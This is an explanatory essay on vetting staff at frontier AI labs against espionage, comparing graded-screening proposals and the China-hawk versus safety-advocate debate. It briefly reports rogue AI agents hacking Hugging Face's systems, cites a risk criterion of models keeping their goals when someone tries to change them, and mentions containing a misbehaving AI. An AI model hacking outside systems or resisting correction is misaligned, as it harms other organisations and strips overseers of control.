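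In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Meta's superintelligence lab occupies a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

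### What the companies confirm

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. An OpenAI spokesperson said its security team has experience in physical security, insider risk and information security. Neither company explained what it asks candidates, which jobs get a deeper check, or what happens to someone who fails one.

In the filing it made with the financial regulator before its November stock-market listing, Anthropic said it expects people to keep applying for jobs "under false identities", and that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how often either happens. But someone who applies under a false name will pass a check of that name against government lists,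 so a lab has to verify applicants' identities to catch them.

OpenAI and some of its former staff disagree about how much an ordinary employee can see. Five people told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in one repository, which led to the complaint that anyone with access to it could read about many projects. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but they can now use AI agents to search it. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main one doesn't contain model weights. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI guards its weights more closely than its training know-how. One of the unnamed sources said that in August 2026 the executive in charge of a new security effort moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto it.

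Senior security staff at both companies know what stronger protection would involve. Dane Stuckey, who runs information security at OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, are listed as contributors to the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, though being listed doesn't imply endorsement. The standard is named after the top level of a five-level scale. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops organised criminals or insiders, and level 5 stops a state that has made the lab a priority target. In a talk published as *Security*, the head of the task force behind the standard guessed that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, but stressed that labs don't publish this. If she is right, most were only beginning to reach the level that would hinder a determined insider.

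### Start with the assets

Companies in other industries already manage foreign staff's access to sensitive technology through technology control plans, which are written access rules that companies also submit with export-licence applications. The Commerce Department looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation in these plans. Just Security published a proposal for frontier labs to adapt the plans and vet staff according to what each person can access.

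A control plan is meant to satisfy export law, which concerns only foreign persons. A lab that copied an ordinary plan unchanged would check a Canadian on a visa but not Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had a green card. To guard against insiders in general, the lab has to apply the same rules to citizens and permanent residents in the same jobs, as Thiergart and colleagues propose.

The lab's first task is to list what it wants to protect. Thiergart and colleagues include the most capable models and the research and software that would help a rival build similar ones. They also include the inputs an attacker could use to poison a model and the outputs a rival could use to imitate it.

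The lab then sorts its jobs by how much damage the person in each one could do. The US government has long sorted its own jobs this way. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*, agency heads assign each national-security position one of three levels. Thiergart and colleagues would use five levels and have the lab reconsider each position every year, or sooner if its duties change.

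A product engineer who can read the whole code repository belongs in a sensitive group, whatever her job title. At a lab with loose access rules, so does almost everyone else. Such a lab has to tighten its rules before it can grade its staff. Otherwise it must either vet thousands of people deeply or wrongly treat most of them as having no access to anything important. The research institute RAND advised labs in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* to reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights. Each person removed from that group is one fewer whose finances and relatives the lab needs to investigate.

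### Match the check to the job

Under Just Security's plan, most employees would face only list screening and an immigration-status check. People who work with unreleased models, or test them for dangerous abilities, would face the review of foreign contacts described earlier. The plan borrows this review from the State Department's arms-export rules, which use the term "substantive contacts" and let a host-government clearance replace the employer's own screening.

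The plan reserves the deepest check for the few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. They would fill in a detailed questionnaire, and the lab would judge the answers by criteria adapted from SEAD-4, the guidelines officials use to decide on security clearances. Those criteria include foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. The guidelines list facts that raise a concern and facts that can settle it, so an applicant with large debts can point to a record of repaying them.

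SEAD-4 would need some rewriting for this purpose because its drafters had US citizens in mind. "Foreign preference" means acting as though one prefers another country to the United States, and using another country's passport can count towards it. But it is not a warning sign when a French engineer uses a French passport. Applying the guidelines would also still take judgement. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *The Personnel Vetting Process* that federal agencies sharing the guidelines can disagree about the same facts because each weighs them against its own mission.

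Thiergart and colleagues attach duties as well as checks to their five levels. At the third level, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, they must also give notice of travel. At the fifth, they accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. These duties give a lab firmer grounds to act than a suspicion about loyalty. Ding hid two Chinese companies from Google, and under such duties the concealment alone would have been enough to remove his access.

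Checks take time, and a lab won't want a new hire to sit idle. Federal agencies sometimes let people begin work after a preliminary review and can withdraw that permission at any time. Thiergart and colleagues would allow provisional access too, if the lab adds other controls in the meantime. The new hire could spend the first weeks on models that are already public.

### Log, check again and hear appeals

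In most industries, a control plan records who opened which file. An AI lab needs to record more, because an employee can get controlled information from a model even when no file contains it. Just Security therefore proposes that labs record what staff type into internal models and what the models answer. These records would help the lab deter and find misuse, and the lab would need them if it had to report a violation to the government. They would also be dangerous because they could include a model's answers about pathogens, and anyone who can read those answers needs at least as much vetting as the people who run the tests.

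Repeat checks matter because, in the known cases, people went wrong after joining. The federal government used to reinvestigate cleared staff every five to ten years. It now also runs automated checks between questionnaires, covering terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and matters specific to each agency. A private lab can't search most government databases, so it depends largely on staff to report their travel and foreign contacts. Thiergart and colleagues propose regular rescreening, plus another check when someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring turns up a warning sign. The lab could suspend the person's access while it investigates.

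Appeals are the least developed part of both proposals. Just Security's plan includes no appeal procedure, and Thiergart and colleagues leave the criteria for decisions to a companion document. Federal practice is an inconsistent model. Walsh and colleagues write that rejected applicants "may have the right to appeal", depending on the agency, and ClearanceJobs (2025), a trade publication, reports that contractors whom an agency finds unsuitable don't always learn why.

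A lab could improve this process with little extra work. It could tell the employee in writing which fact caused concern, unless that would expose an informant, and let them correct any error. Someone outside the security team could then decide whether to restrict the employee's access. The decision should cover only access, so that an engineer who can't work on model weights keeps the job and moves to another project.

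Donovan, a former White House official who worked on research security, points out in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (2026) that people whom the government excludes take their ideas with them. This is a reason beyond fairness to prefer reassignment to dismissal. The American authorities detained and deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen in the 1950s on suspicion of communist sympathies, and he went on to build China's missile programme. One case doesn't establish a pattern, and a real spy would also carry knowledge home. But if most people who fail a screen are innocent, as the earlier arithmetic suggests, dismissing them sends a good deal of expertise to competitors for little gain in security.

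### Three employees

The table combines the two proposals and applies these steps to a product engineer, a tester who looks for biological or cyber capabilities in unreleased models, and an engineer who can copy weights. Thiergart and colleagues put custodians of weights at their highest level, but the tester's place at the middle level is an inference from the duties they assign to that level.

| | Product engineer | Capability tester | Engineer who can copy weights |
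|---|---|---|---|
| What they can reach | Released models and product code | Unreleased models, often with weaker safeguards | The numbers that make up the best models |
| Worst likely harm | A leak of product plans | Dangerous or export-controlled information leaves the lab | A rival or hostile state gets the whole model |
| Before access | Identity, list and status checks | The same, plus a review of contacts and outside work | The same, plus a long questionnaire, interviews and SEAD-4 criteria |
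| During the work | No route to weights or unreleased models | The lab logs every prompt and answer | A second person approves each sensitive operation |
| Later | Rescreening about every 18 months | Duty to report foreign contacts and second jobs | Rescreening about every 13 months and close monitoring |

Suppose the product engineer is an Indian citizen on a visa who builds billing software. Her checks would take minutes under Just Security's plan. Thiergart and colleagues would also have her fill in the "Private SF-86", which they want from every employee because people change jobs and an attacker may begin with a junior account. But their standard already calls for new screening when someone moves to a more sensitive role. As long as the engineer can't reach anything valuable, a list of her relatives is of little use to the lab, and the simpler check seems enough.

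Suppose the tester is an American citizen from Chengdu who visits her parents every year and once gave a lecture at a Chinese university. The reviewer should ask whether anyone there pays her, whether anyone asks about her work, and whom she would tell if they did. Visiting her parents shouldn't count against her. If she left a current paid post off the form, the lab should suspend her access until she explains it. If she were a Chinese citizen on a visa, export law could keep her out of weapons-related tests even if the review went well, because the lab would be unlikely to get the licence.

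The engineer with access to the weights might be a man born in Ohio with no relatives abroad and $200,000 of gambling debts. A nationality rule would not cover him, and he would pass a review limited to foreign contacts. The SEAD-4 criteria include finances to identify such people. Theft by him would be at least as serious as theft by a foreign colleague because, according to RAND, whoever holds the weights has a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

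### Controls that don't judge the person

A lab can also make theft hard for everyone without guessing who is a thief. Under two-person approval, nobody can move weights or change the keys that protect them without a colleague's consent. The rule works equally against a spy, a man with gambling debts and an honest engineer whose mother is under threat in Wuhan. That engineer can also truthfully tell whoever is threatening her that he can't do it alone. The rule fails if both people collude, or if the second approves requests without reading them. Rotating the pairs makes collusion harder. Thiergart and colleagues would also require at least one of the two to have passed the deepest vetting.

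Limits on copying require even less trust in staff. In the SL5 design, the weights sit in an isolated enclave whose outgoing link is physically slow. If the link carries 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who used all of it undetected would need about 230 days to copy a two-terabyte model. At one megabyte a second, the theft would take 23 days, so the lab must choose the limit carefully. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact number open. The method also works only if the weights are much larger than anything the lab needs to send out, so it suits a model that researchers use internally better than one that serves millions of customers.

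Such a limit would have stopped a thief who uploaded weights the way Ding uploaded documents, without anyone having to make a judgment about China. Simpler steps also help, such as encrypting the weights and giving access only to people whose role requires it, which RAND lists among its basic controls.

These measures slow research. Under the SL5 standard, engineers couldn't write and run code interactively inside the enclave, because the lab would have to test and sign all code first. A lab that trains a model across several sites might have to carry data between them on encrypted disks. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. Vetting slows research less, since a researcher can work at full speed once she has passed it.

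Technical controls are weakest at protecting training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), counts 44 ways to steal this know-how and notes that some of it can be conveyed in a short conversation. According to the report, weights can be kept on a few secured servers, but methods are also found in documents, chat messages and people's memories.

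The report's main answer is to divide the knowledge, so that few people know a complete method and each group sees only what it needs. This doesn't depend on nationality either, but it burdens a lab more than locking up files does. Researchers learn from one another's failed experiments, and labs have kept their culture open partly because it attracts good people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think labs might need isolated buildings and limits on travel, remote work and communication, as well as intensive vetting, to protect against the most capable states. They don't recommend protecting everything this way, so each lab has to decide which ideas are worth the trouble.

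The SL5 standard combines these measures to address the insider threat. Technical controls could provide most of the protection for weights, with vetting for the few people able to defeat those controls. Protecting research ideas depends much more on whether staff are trustworthy and willing to stay.

### Cost and privacy

Donovan notes that start-ups and small firms can't afford to sponsor government-style vetting for all their employees. For a large lab, grading the checks removes much of this problem. Suppose 2,600 of a lab's 3,000 staff need a 15-minute check, 350 need a five-hour review of contacts and 50 need a 40-hour investigation. One round takes about 4,400 hours, roughly a year's work for two investigators. Giving everyone the 40-hour investigation would take 60 investigators a year. A lab with 30 researchers who all handle the weights gains nothing from grading, because they all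 need the deep investigation, but 30 of those would cost less than one engineer's yearly salary.

Researchers also move often between labs, so several companies might investigate the same person within a few years. In 2025, Anna Puglisi of the Hoover Institution suggested to the Senate a "pre-check" for scientists who want to work with the national laboratories, according to MeriTalk. AI companies could share a similar check. But a mistake in a shared file would affect the researcher at every employer in the field, so a shared system would need a stronger right of appeal than a single company's.

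Privacy is a harder problem. A completed Private SF-86 lists a person's debts, relatives and foreign friends, which a foreign intelligence service would want to know in order to pressure them. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-investigation records of more than 21 million people, and American officials suspected China. A lab that collected such forms from thousands of employees would create a new target. It would be safer to collect them from 50 people, keep the files away from managers, and delete information once the vetting decision no longer depends on it. Thiergart and colleagues also say it is unresolved how far a lab can monitor staff in states with strict privacy laws, including Illinois and California, where the consumer-report law adds its own conditions.

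### Foreign contacts and secret advice

A review of foreign contacts can work as a nationality test even if it never mentions nationality. Someone from Shanghai will stay in contact with Chinese citizens as long as her parents are alive, while a colleague from Toronto will have no contacts worth reporting. If the lab simply counts contacts, it will restrict the same people as a rule about national origin would, including American citizens.

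A lab can ask about specific kinds of foreign ties. A salary from a foreign university, a contract with a talent plan or repeated questions from an official all bear on whether someone might pass on secrets. A weekly call to a parent does not, though it may be a reason to offer the researcher protection and a second approver for sensitive work. The lab could also compare outcomes by country. If staff with relatives in China lose access far more often than staff with relatives in France and otherwise similar files, the reviewers are probably reacting to the country.

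Some officials have the opposite complaint about such judgement. Paul Dabbar, who had overseen science at the Energy Department, told the same Senate hearing that the national laboratories' rules left too much "flexibility and discretion" to staff. He wanted senior officials to personally approve foreign nationals from high-risk countries. Written criteria and a record of reasons would meet part of his concern and part of the employees', since he and they both fear decisions that nobody can check.

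If government officials sent the lab only a recommendation about access, as Just Security proposes, the lab couldn't tell whether a warning was based on an intercepted call or on a mix-up between two people with the same name. It would almost certainly follow the recommendation anyway, because executives wouldn't want to explain later why the company had ignored it. The employee would lose the work without learning why, and might not learn that the government was involved.

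The government could reduce this danger without revealing its sources. It could state the general kind of concern, such as an undisclosed job or contact with an intelligence officer, and set an expiry date for its advice. An independent reviewer with a clearance could read the file and hear from the employee. Without such safeguards, labs would be better off with their own imperfect checks, because employees can at least respond to them.

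### Spies who pass

A trained agent can anticipate every question on the form and build an ordinary-looking life that fits the answers. Private investigators can't see intelligence files or issue orders as government investigators can, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is "inherently limited". They ask whether labs can reach the security they want without government help.

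Vetting still makes a spy's job harder. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, RAND expects attackers to use bribes and extortion, among other methods. A lab that knows about an employee's debts or frightened relatives can help before someone exploits them. A false answer on a form gives the lab grounds to act even if it can't prove espionage, and an agent has to keep up the lie at each new screening.

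None of this justifies letting someone who has passed every check copy the weights alone. Thiergart and colleagues cite the limits of private vetting as a reason to require two-person approval, even for the most deeply vetted people.

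## Why do China hawks and AI safety advocates disagree about this?

China hawks and AI safety advocates disagree more about which danger comes first than about how strict hiring rules should be. The hawks who have written in most detail about security at the frontier labs don't ask for a ban on Chinese staff, and some safety advocates would accept stricter hiring rules than those hawks propose. Each camp's priorities affect how much it values keeping foreign researchers, whom it trusts to vet them, and whether it wants any dealings with scientists in China.

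### What the hawks want done about staff

Mahmood told Congress that a company's secrets are only as secure as its least trustworthy researcher, and that Chinese law leaves researchers from China little choice but to help Beijing. Yet none of his proposals restricts whom a lab may hire. He would let the Pentagon set minimum security standards for every large AI developer, including those that don't sell to it, and these standards could require labs to report attempted breaches by hostile states. He also proposes mock attacks, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), that could test for compromised insiders, but only at labs that volunteered.

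The mismatch may come from Mahmood's view that insiders are only one of several routes. He says Chinese companies prefer distillation, in which they question an American model through fake accounts and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million such exchanges from about 24,000 accounts, and removing its Chinese staff would not have prevented them. Mahmood also lists talent among China's weaknesses, alongside capital and chips, and a ban would send China some of the talent he says it lacks.

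His main example of a compromised insider has weakened since he testified in April. He said an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted Linwei Ding's thefts from Google, but the judge has since thrown out Ding's espionage convictions.

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) compares the labs to private nuclear facilities. Arnold, a political scientist who has written books on the harms of government secrecy, would leave low-risk models almost alone and require safety tests and disclosure for intermediate ones. Staff working on high-risk models would need "federal vetting and clearance", continuous security training and a place in an insider-threat programme. A task force of lab executives, scientists and security officials would decide which models are high-risk. One of his criteria is whether a model keeps its goals when someone tries to change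 them, a classic worry of AI safety advocates.

Arnold never mentions nationality in his proposals for staff, and he doesn't discuss the fact that a clearance rule would bar nearly every foreign national from working on the most advanced models.

The most detailed hawkish text is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from the consultancy Gladstone AI. It draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists to work out how the United States could run a government-backed project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task. Harris and Harris call all the frontier labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". According to intelligence professionals they interviewed, Beijing pressures Chinese nationals by first limiting their relatives' health care or careers, and can go on to seize property, imprison family members and intimidate people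 on American soil. They say it also does this to some US citizens of Chinese origin.

Harris and Harris's most striking story is about a power cut at a student dormitory in Berkeley. Chinese students there supposedly panicked because they had to check in with handlers at set times and feared that a parent might lose her insulin if they missed a check-in. The story passed from the students to a resident adviser, to counterintelligence staff, to an unnamed former official and then to Harris and Harris. It could be true, but nobody has confirmed it publicly.

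After describing this coercion, Harris and Harris recommend that the government find a way to "vet, clear, and hire" the best researchers from abroad. They would expand the limited access authorizations open to some permanent residents. They also propose asking staff about relatives and travel, monitoring their communications, and inspecting their personal phones and laptops. An executive order would let labs hire and dismiss people based on the results of these checks. Such an order might bring the labs under the national-security exception in employment law.

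These questions are a better fit than a ban on Chinese citizens for the threat that Harris and Harris describe. But they would be a heavy burden on Chinese Americans, most of whom have never been approached by a foreign official.

### Safety advocates who want locked-down labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner belongs to both camps. He worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems smarter than people, and in 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay series about a race with China to build them. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he argued that a country one or two years ahead has time to make superintelligence safe, while one only a month or two ahead will skip precautions to keep its lead. He also thought a lab needs good security to contain a misbehaving AI.

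He proposed that researchers work in rooms built for classified material, hold security clearances, take regular integrity tests, and accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave their jobs. He believed that only dozens of people at a lab need the full details of any one breakthrough, so the lab could concentrate on those people. His list contains no rule about nationality, but the clearance requirement would exclude most foreign nationals, as Arnold's would.

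OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. He said the real reason was that he had warned the board about foreign espionage, according to *spy mania!* by the journalist Jasmine Sun on jasmi.news. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said someone in human resources had told him it was racist to worry about Chinese spying. The next month, OpenAI told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure, and disputed his description of its security. Outsiders can't settle which account is right, but the story persuaded many people that labs avoid the subject for fear of looking prejudiced.

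Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who believes China already has spies in the labs, wants mandatory background checks and the kind of security a nationalised industry would have. According to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, he might also accept limits on hiring foreign nationals like those aerospace contractors face. Although his greatest fear is that AI will destroy humanity, he goes further than Mahmood on staffing.

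Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, has a wider idea of what needs protecting. According to Mint, she told Fox News Digital that a spy can learn enough from what a company is working on and who its partners are, without stealing a model. By that standard, a lab would have to vet lawyers, sales staff and executives' assistants as closely as researchers. Graded vetting would save much less effort, since far more jobs would count as sensitive.

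The table sets out what each proposal would mean for a Chinese citizen on a work visa, alongside two plans for graded vetting.

| Proposal | Rule about staff | Effect on a Chinese citizen on a visa |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmood | No hiring rule; security standards, incident reports, voluntary mock attacks | Depends on what the Pentagon's standards require |
| Arnold | Federal vetting and clearance for high-risk models | Excluded from those models under today's clearance rules |
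| Harris and Harris | Intense vetting and monitoring, and a new clearance process | Could qualify, though family or money in China would count heavily |
| Aschenbrenner in Situational Awareness | Clearances, integrity tests, constant monitoring | Excluded from secured work under today's clearance rules |
| Coxon, as reported by NDTV | Mandatory checks, possibly hiring limits | Possibly excluded |
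| Thiergart and colleagues | Vetting that deepens with access | Could qualify; which screening would suffice is unresolved |
| Just Security | Vetting that deepens with access, plus export licences | Could qualify, but probably not for weapons-related tests |

Of these proposals, Arnold's and Aschenbrenner's would exclude the most people, and neither includes a nationality rule. Writers who sound more alarmed about China do not always propose excluding more people.

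### Which danger comes first

China hawks mostly fear that the Chinese state will get the most powerful AI first, or get a copy soon after an American lab builds it, so a foreign agent at OpenAI is close to their worst case. AI safety advocates fear an AI system that its developers can't control, which an American company could build even if it employed no spies. In July 2026, according to Mint, OpenAI disclosed that rogue AI agents had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Better staff vetting would not have prevented that attack.

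The fears of China hawks and AI safety advocates can support the same vetting rule. Someone who steals a model also gets rid of its safeguards, and if a Beijing lab suddenly catches up, everyone has a reason to hurry. Aschenbrenner's argument for clearances rests on both points. Harris and Harris likewise warn that superintelligence may be impossible to control, and say that whether it can be controlled should weigh heavily in deciding whether to build it.

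China hawks and AI safety advocates disagree about how much it matters if vetting slows research. Harris and Harris see slower research as a downside of good security and want the government to help pay for tools that reduce the delay, because they think falling behind China would be just as bad as having the labs' work stolen. Someone who thinks the labs are moving too fast to stay in control has less reason to mind the delay. Coxon can therefore recommend aerospace-style hiring rules without worrying much about their effect on a lab's output, which is a major concern for a hawk who wants America to win the race.

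Safety advocates who think American labs are the more careful ones face a harder choice. They want those labs to keep their lead and so have time to be cautious. But if half the people who test models for dangerous behaviour are foreign nationals, a rule that removes them would delay the models and make them less safe. Nobody has published the share of foreign nationals on the labs' safety teams, so the size of this effect is unknown.

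### Is losing a researcher a security loss?

The two camps' views on talent depend partly on how they think China makes progress. Mahmood pointed out that Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones, and argued that copying would naturally produce such a steady gap but independent work would be unlikely to. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate six days later that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies but that other factors matter at least as much. She accepted that American labs are exposed to insiders, but said that Chinese scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative" and that it would be a mistake to make policy as if all their progress came from theft.

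On the hawks' side, Harris and Harris give Toner some support. They call the Chinese labs genuine contenders even without espionage, and credit DeepSeek with three simple techniques that made its training more than ten times as efficient. A steady gap could also have other causes. For example, Chinese companies have had fewer advanced chips, and both countries' researchers read the same published papers. If Toner is right, a good researcher who moves from San Francisco to Hangzhou helps China more than stolen notes would.

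In Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race*, Noah Smith, an economics blogger who wants the United States to stay ahead of China, listed pushing out Chinese AI researchers as a leading way for the Trump administration to waste the US advantage. He shares the hawks' goal, and for that reason opposes what some of them want. Contributors to Just Security similarly argue that presuming every foreign national is a risk would undercut the advantage that vetting is supposed to protect.

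The hawks' own claims about know-how make a ban risky. Researchers told Harris and Harris that one good idea can make training ten times as efficient and takes ten minutes to explain to another expert. Hawks fear spies for this reason, but a researcher whom a lab dismisses for holding a Chinese passport could pass on such an idea just as easily. Harris and Harris acknowledge that a national project would have to decide what to do with researchers who fail its checks, and their discussion of the government's tools for this is partly redacted.

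Under the earlier middle estimate, a ban on Chinese citizens would remove 175 of a lab's 1,000 researchers. If one in five then joined a Chinese competitor, 35 people would bring it recent knowledge of how the lab trains its models. The hawks' best reply is that this knowledge becomes outdated, while a spy who kept his job would go on sending new material. Aschenbrenner estimated in Situational Awareness that better methods make the same computing power go about three times as far each year. On that trend, the methods the 35 remember would be about a third as efficient as the lab's current ones after a year and a tenth as efficient after two.

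That reply is weaker than it looks, because the 35 would also bring the skill to invent new methods, which lasts much longer than any particular secret. Under these assumptions, the transfer to China is also certain, while the spy is only suspected. A ban is better if at least one of the 175 is a productive spy whom no other measure would stop, and if few of the others go to competitors. People who assume the labs are already full of spies find both conditions easy to believe.

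Aschenbrenner also argued that security is worth a slower pace, because a country that keeps its secrets while moving at 90 per cent of full speed is better off than one that loses them all. This argument works for locked doors and monitored computers, which slow everyone a little. It works less well for a ban, because losing 175 of 1,000 researchers is more than a 10 per cent loss, and some of them would go on to work for a rival. He also assumed the worst case, in which China steals everything at once. In 2024 he predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but his prediction is hard to check because there is no public record of what has leaked.

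The Splice Today column *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question* imagines an American engineer applying to lead model training at a flagship Chinese lab. It argues that Beijing would never allow this, and that the asymmetry means America is losing. But the asymmetry is also why so many of the world's researchers work in California. China's restrictions protect its secrets but limit it to recruiting almost entirely at home, which is easier for a country that trains more than half of the field's prominent authors. The United States trains far fewer, so the same policy would do it much more harm.

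### Dealing with researchers in China

Many AI safety advocates think the United States and China will eventually have to agree on limits for the most dangerous systems, since an accident in either country could harm both. Smith, in Noahpinion, also hopes for an agreement but thinks China is much more likely to cooperate if the United States is comfortably ahead. Aschenbrenner similarly wants the lead as a margin for safety, but he expects a race, while Smith thinks a deal is possible.

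Some safety researchers talk with Chinese scientists as part of their job, because everyone gains if a laboratory in Shanghai learns how to stop a model from helping to design a pathogen. They are wary of screening for foreign contacts, since it would pick up a monthly call with a professor in Beijing about safety tests.

Funding agencies already have this problem. Under the Pentagon's evolving rules for the university research it funds, co-authoring a paper with a scientist in China is not enough to lose a grant, and officials must look at each academic's outside funding and affiliations. Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) reports that people involved in the programme worried that software would fail to tell a spy who passes energy research to China from a Chinese professor who publishes studies of AI safety. Frontier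 labs could make this distinction more easily if they asked staff to register outside collaborations in advance, because staff can easily describe a published safety project but not a secret arrangement.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published a related argument against treating links between American and Chinese AI as zero-sum, since cutting them could leave American defenders worse off. It cited Hugging Face's experience after the July attack, when safeguards on the hosted AI models it first tried blocked its request to analyse the attackers' code. This example concerns access to models, so it is weak evidence about who should work at a lab.

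Hawkish professionals may be less united against cooperation than they sound. Sun, in jasmi.news, cites a study by Michael Cerny and Rory Truex of people who work in foreign policy. About a quarter of them reported professional pressure to take a harder line on China, and many feared seeming naive or compromised because of their ties to the country. Most were open to working with China on shared problems, and more than 90 per cent thought the president should not declare a new Cold War. The respondents were not AI specialists, and survey results depend on who replies. But if the same pressure exists in AI policy, some people who publicly support exclusion may privately have doubts.

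### Who should decide about a person?

According to The Tribune, the eleven senators who wanted Chinese citizens out of the national laboratories saw a complete ban as the only reliable safeguard. Who does the vetting hardly matters to people who hold this view, but anyone who rejects it has to say whom they trust to do it.

Aschenbrenner trusts the government, with reservations. In Situational Awareness he wrote that only the state has the legal authority to vet people intensely and threaten them with prison for leaks, and that private companies lack enough experience with foreign intelligence services. He conceded that the government's own record is imperfect, and he listed the theft of its security-clearance files among the things hostile states have already done.

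Harris and Harris are even more critical of the existing system. Security professionals told them that the Top Secret clearance process is too slow and ignores useful evidence, such as foreign-language sources and much of what is public online. One expert said that an applicant's criminal record in one county can be completely unknown after he moves across the country. Harris and Harris want private firms to do more of the checking and the government to certify the results. Mahmood has a similar complaint about expertise at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which he wants to be a first line of defence. The centre has 20 to 30 full-time employees and has received $30 million in total since 2023.

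Some of the distrust on the other side concerns motives. Sun wrote in jasmi.news that American leaders have often cited the threat of foreign authoritarianism to justify expanding surveillance at home, and that American companies profit from playing up the danger from China. Safety advocates who worry about a few people controlling superintelligence have another reason for caution, because a government that decides who may work on the most powerful models has a good deal of control over those models. Harris and Harris accept the general point, and say a national project would need checks modelled on the nuclear chain of command so that no single person or group could use the technology alone. They don't propose a similar check on the people who would vet researchers.

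The Pentagon's university programme gives an idea of what official vetting looks like when it is underfunded. In May 2025 the department's inspector general found that two people were overseeing more than 27,000 research awards. Working on nothing else all year, they would have about nine minutes for each award. The Pentagon responded by looking for automated screening tools. David Cattler, who led the agency that screens people for clearances until September 2025, told Military Times that such tools are extremely useful for finding patterns, but that human analysts have to judge context and intent. Some academics feared a repeat of the China Initiative, this time with mistakes made by software.

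The June order against Anthropic's models added to the doubts. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers AI safety, speculated that senior officials had only just discovered that no model is completely immune to jailbreaks, and that they used export controls as the "closest thing to pulling the plug" they had. If so, officials acted on a fear that safety advocates had voiced for years. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, joked that Americans in AI governance could no longer make fun of Europe's approach. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* includes both comments and cites a person familiar with the administration's thinking, who told Axios that Anthropic and the officials "just speak different languages".

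These reactions help explain why people who agree that labs need outside help with vetting still hesitate to ask for it. A lab that invites the government to check its staff gives officials a list of its foreign employees. Whether that is safe depends on what the Commerce Department asks for in its next letter.

### Whose colleagues?

Safety researchers inside the labs also work every day with people a ban would remove, while a senator who reads about Chinese nationals at the national laboratories has probably met none of them. A senior researcher at a leading lab told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of its researchers were born abroad and that a fairly high portion were Chinese nationals.

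Sun, who reported on the subject for Business Insider, thinks there probably are Chinese and Russian spies in Silicon Valley, but in jasmi.news she objected to how people in the industry look for them. A dance partner at a bar had called one of her sources a "honeypot", meaning a woman who seduces people for their secrets. Sun had also seen many posts telling men that an attractive Chinese woman who talks to them is probably a spy. She wrote that labs have entire teams with no American passport holders, and that many talented Chinese people were turning down AI jobs or having to go home because of the suspicion and the visa trouble that followed. She doesn't say how many, and people who agree to talk to a journalist about spy fever are more likely than most to have suffered from it.

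Knowing researchers personally has some drawbacks as a guide to policy. Colleagues are bad at spotting a careful thief. For example, Google's engineers worked beside Linwei Ding for years. Harris and Harris criticise researchers in Silicon Valley for hiring through their own social circles with little thought for national security. But colleagues know things that an outside investigator would miss, such as that someone's yearly trip to Chengdu is to see a sick father.

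Personal ties don't determine people's views on vetting. Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic but favours strict checks and possibly limits on hiring, while Smith, an economics writer outside the labs, wants Chinese researchers to stay.

### Has the split weakened joint action?

The quarrel over staff doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, because measures that both camps support have also made little progress. In its defence act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write a framework for cyber and physical security in AI, which few people in either camp would oppose. Mahmood complained in April 2026 that the act set no deadline, covered only the Pentagon's contractors, and had produced nothing the public could read. He also had to ask Congress again for whistleblower protection at AI companies, almost a year after Senator Grassley introduced a bill on this.

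People who want the government to leave the industry alone oppose both camps. Arnold says they include the labs and their lobbyists, some conservatives and policymakers focused on innovation. President Trump rejected calls for AI regulation in his September 2026 speech to the United Nations, according to Mint. The labs also have a commercial reason to delay improving security. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes faster innovation, argued in IFP (2025), its advice to the government on AI policy, that a company that spends enough to keep out China's best hackers risks falling behind competitors that don't, so each waits for the others. Aschenbrenner makes the same argument. The institute proposed that the government help with security in "Special Compute Zones", regions set aside for building AI data centres. This plan doesn't depend on who works in the zones.

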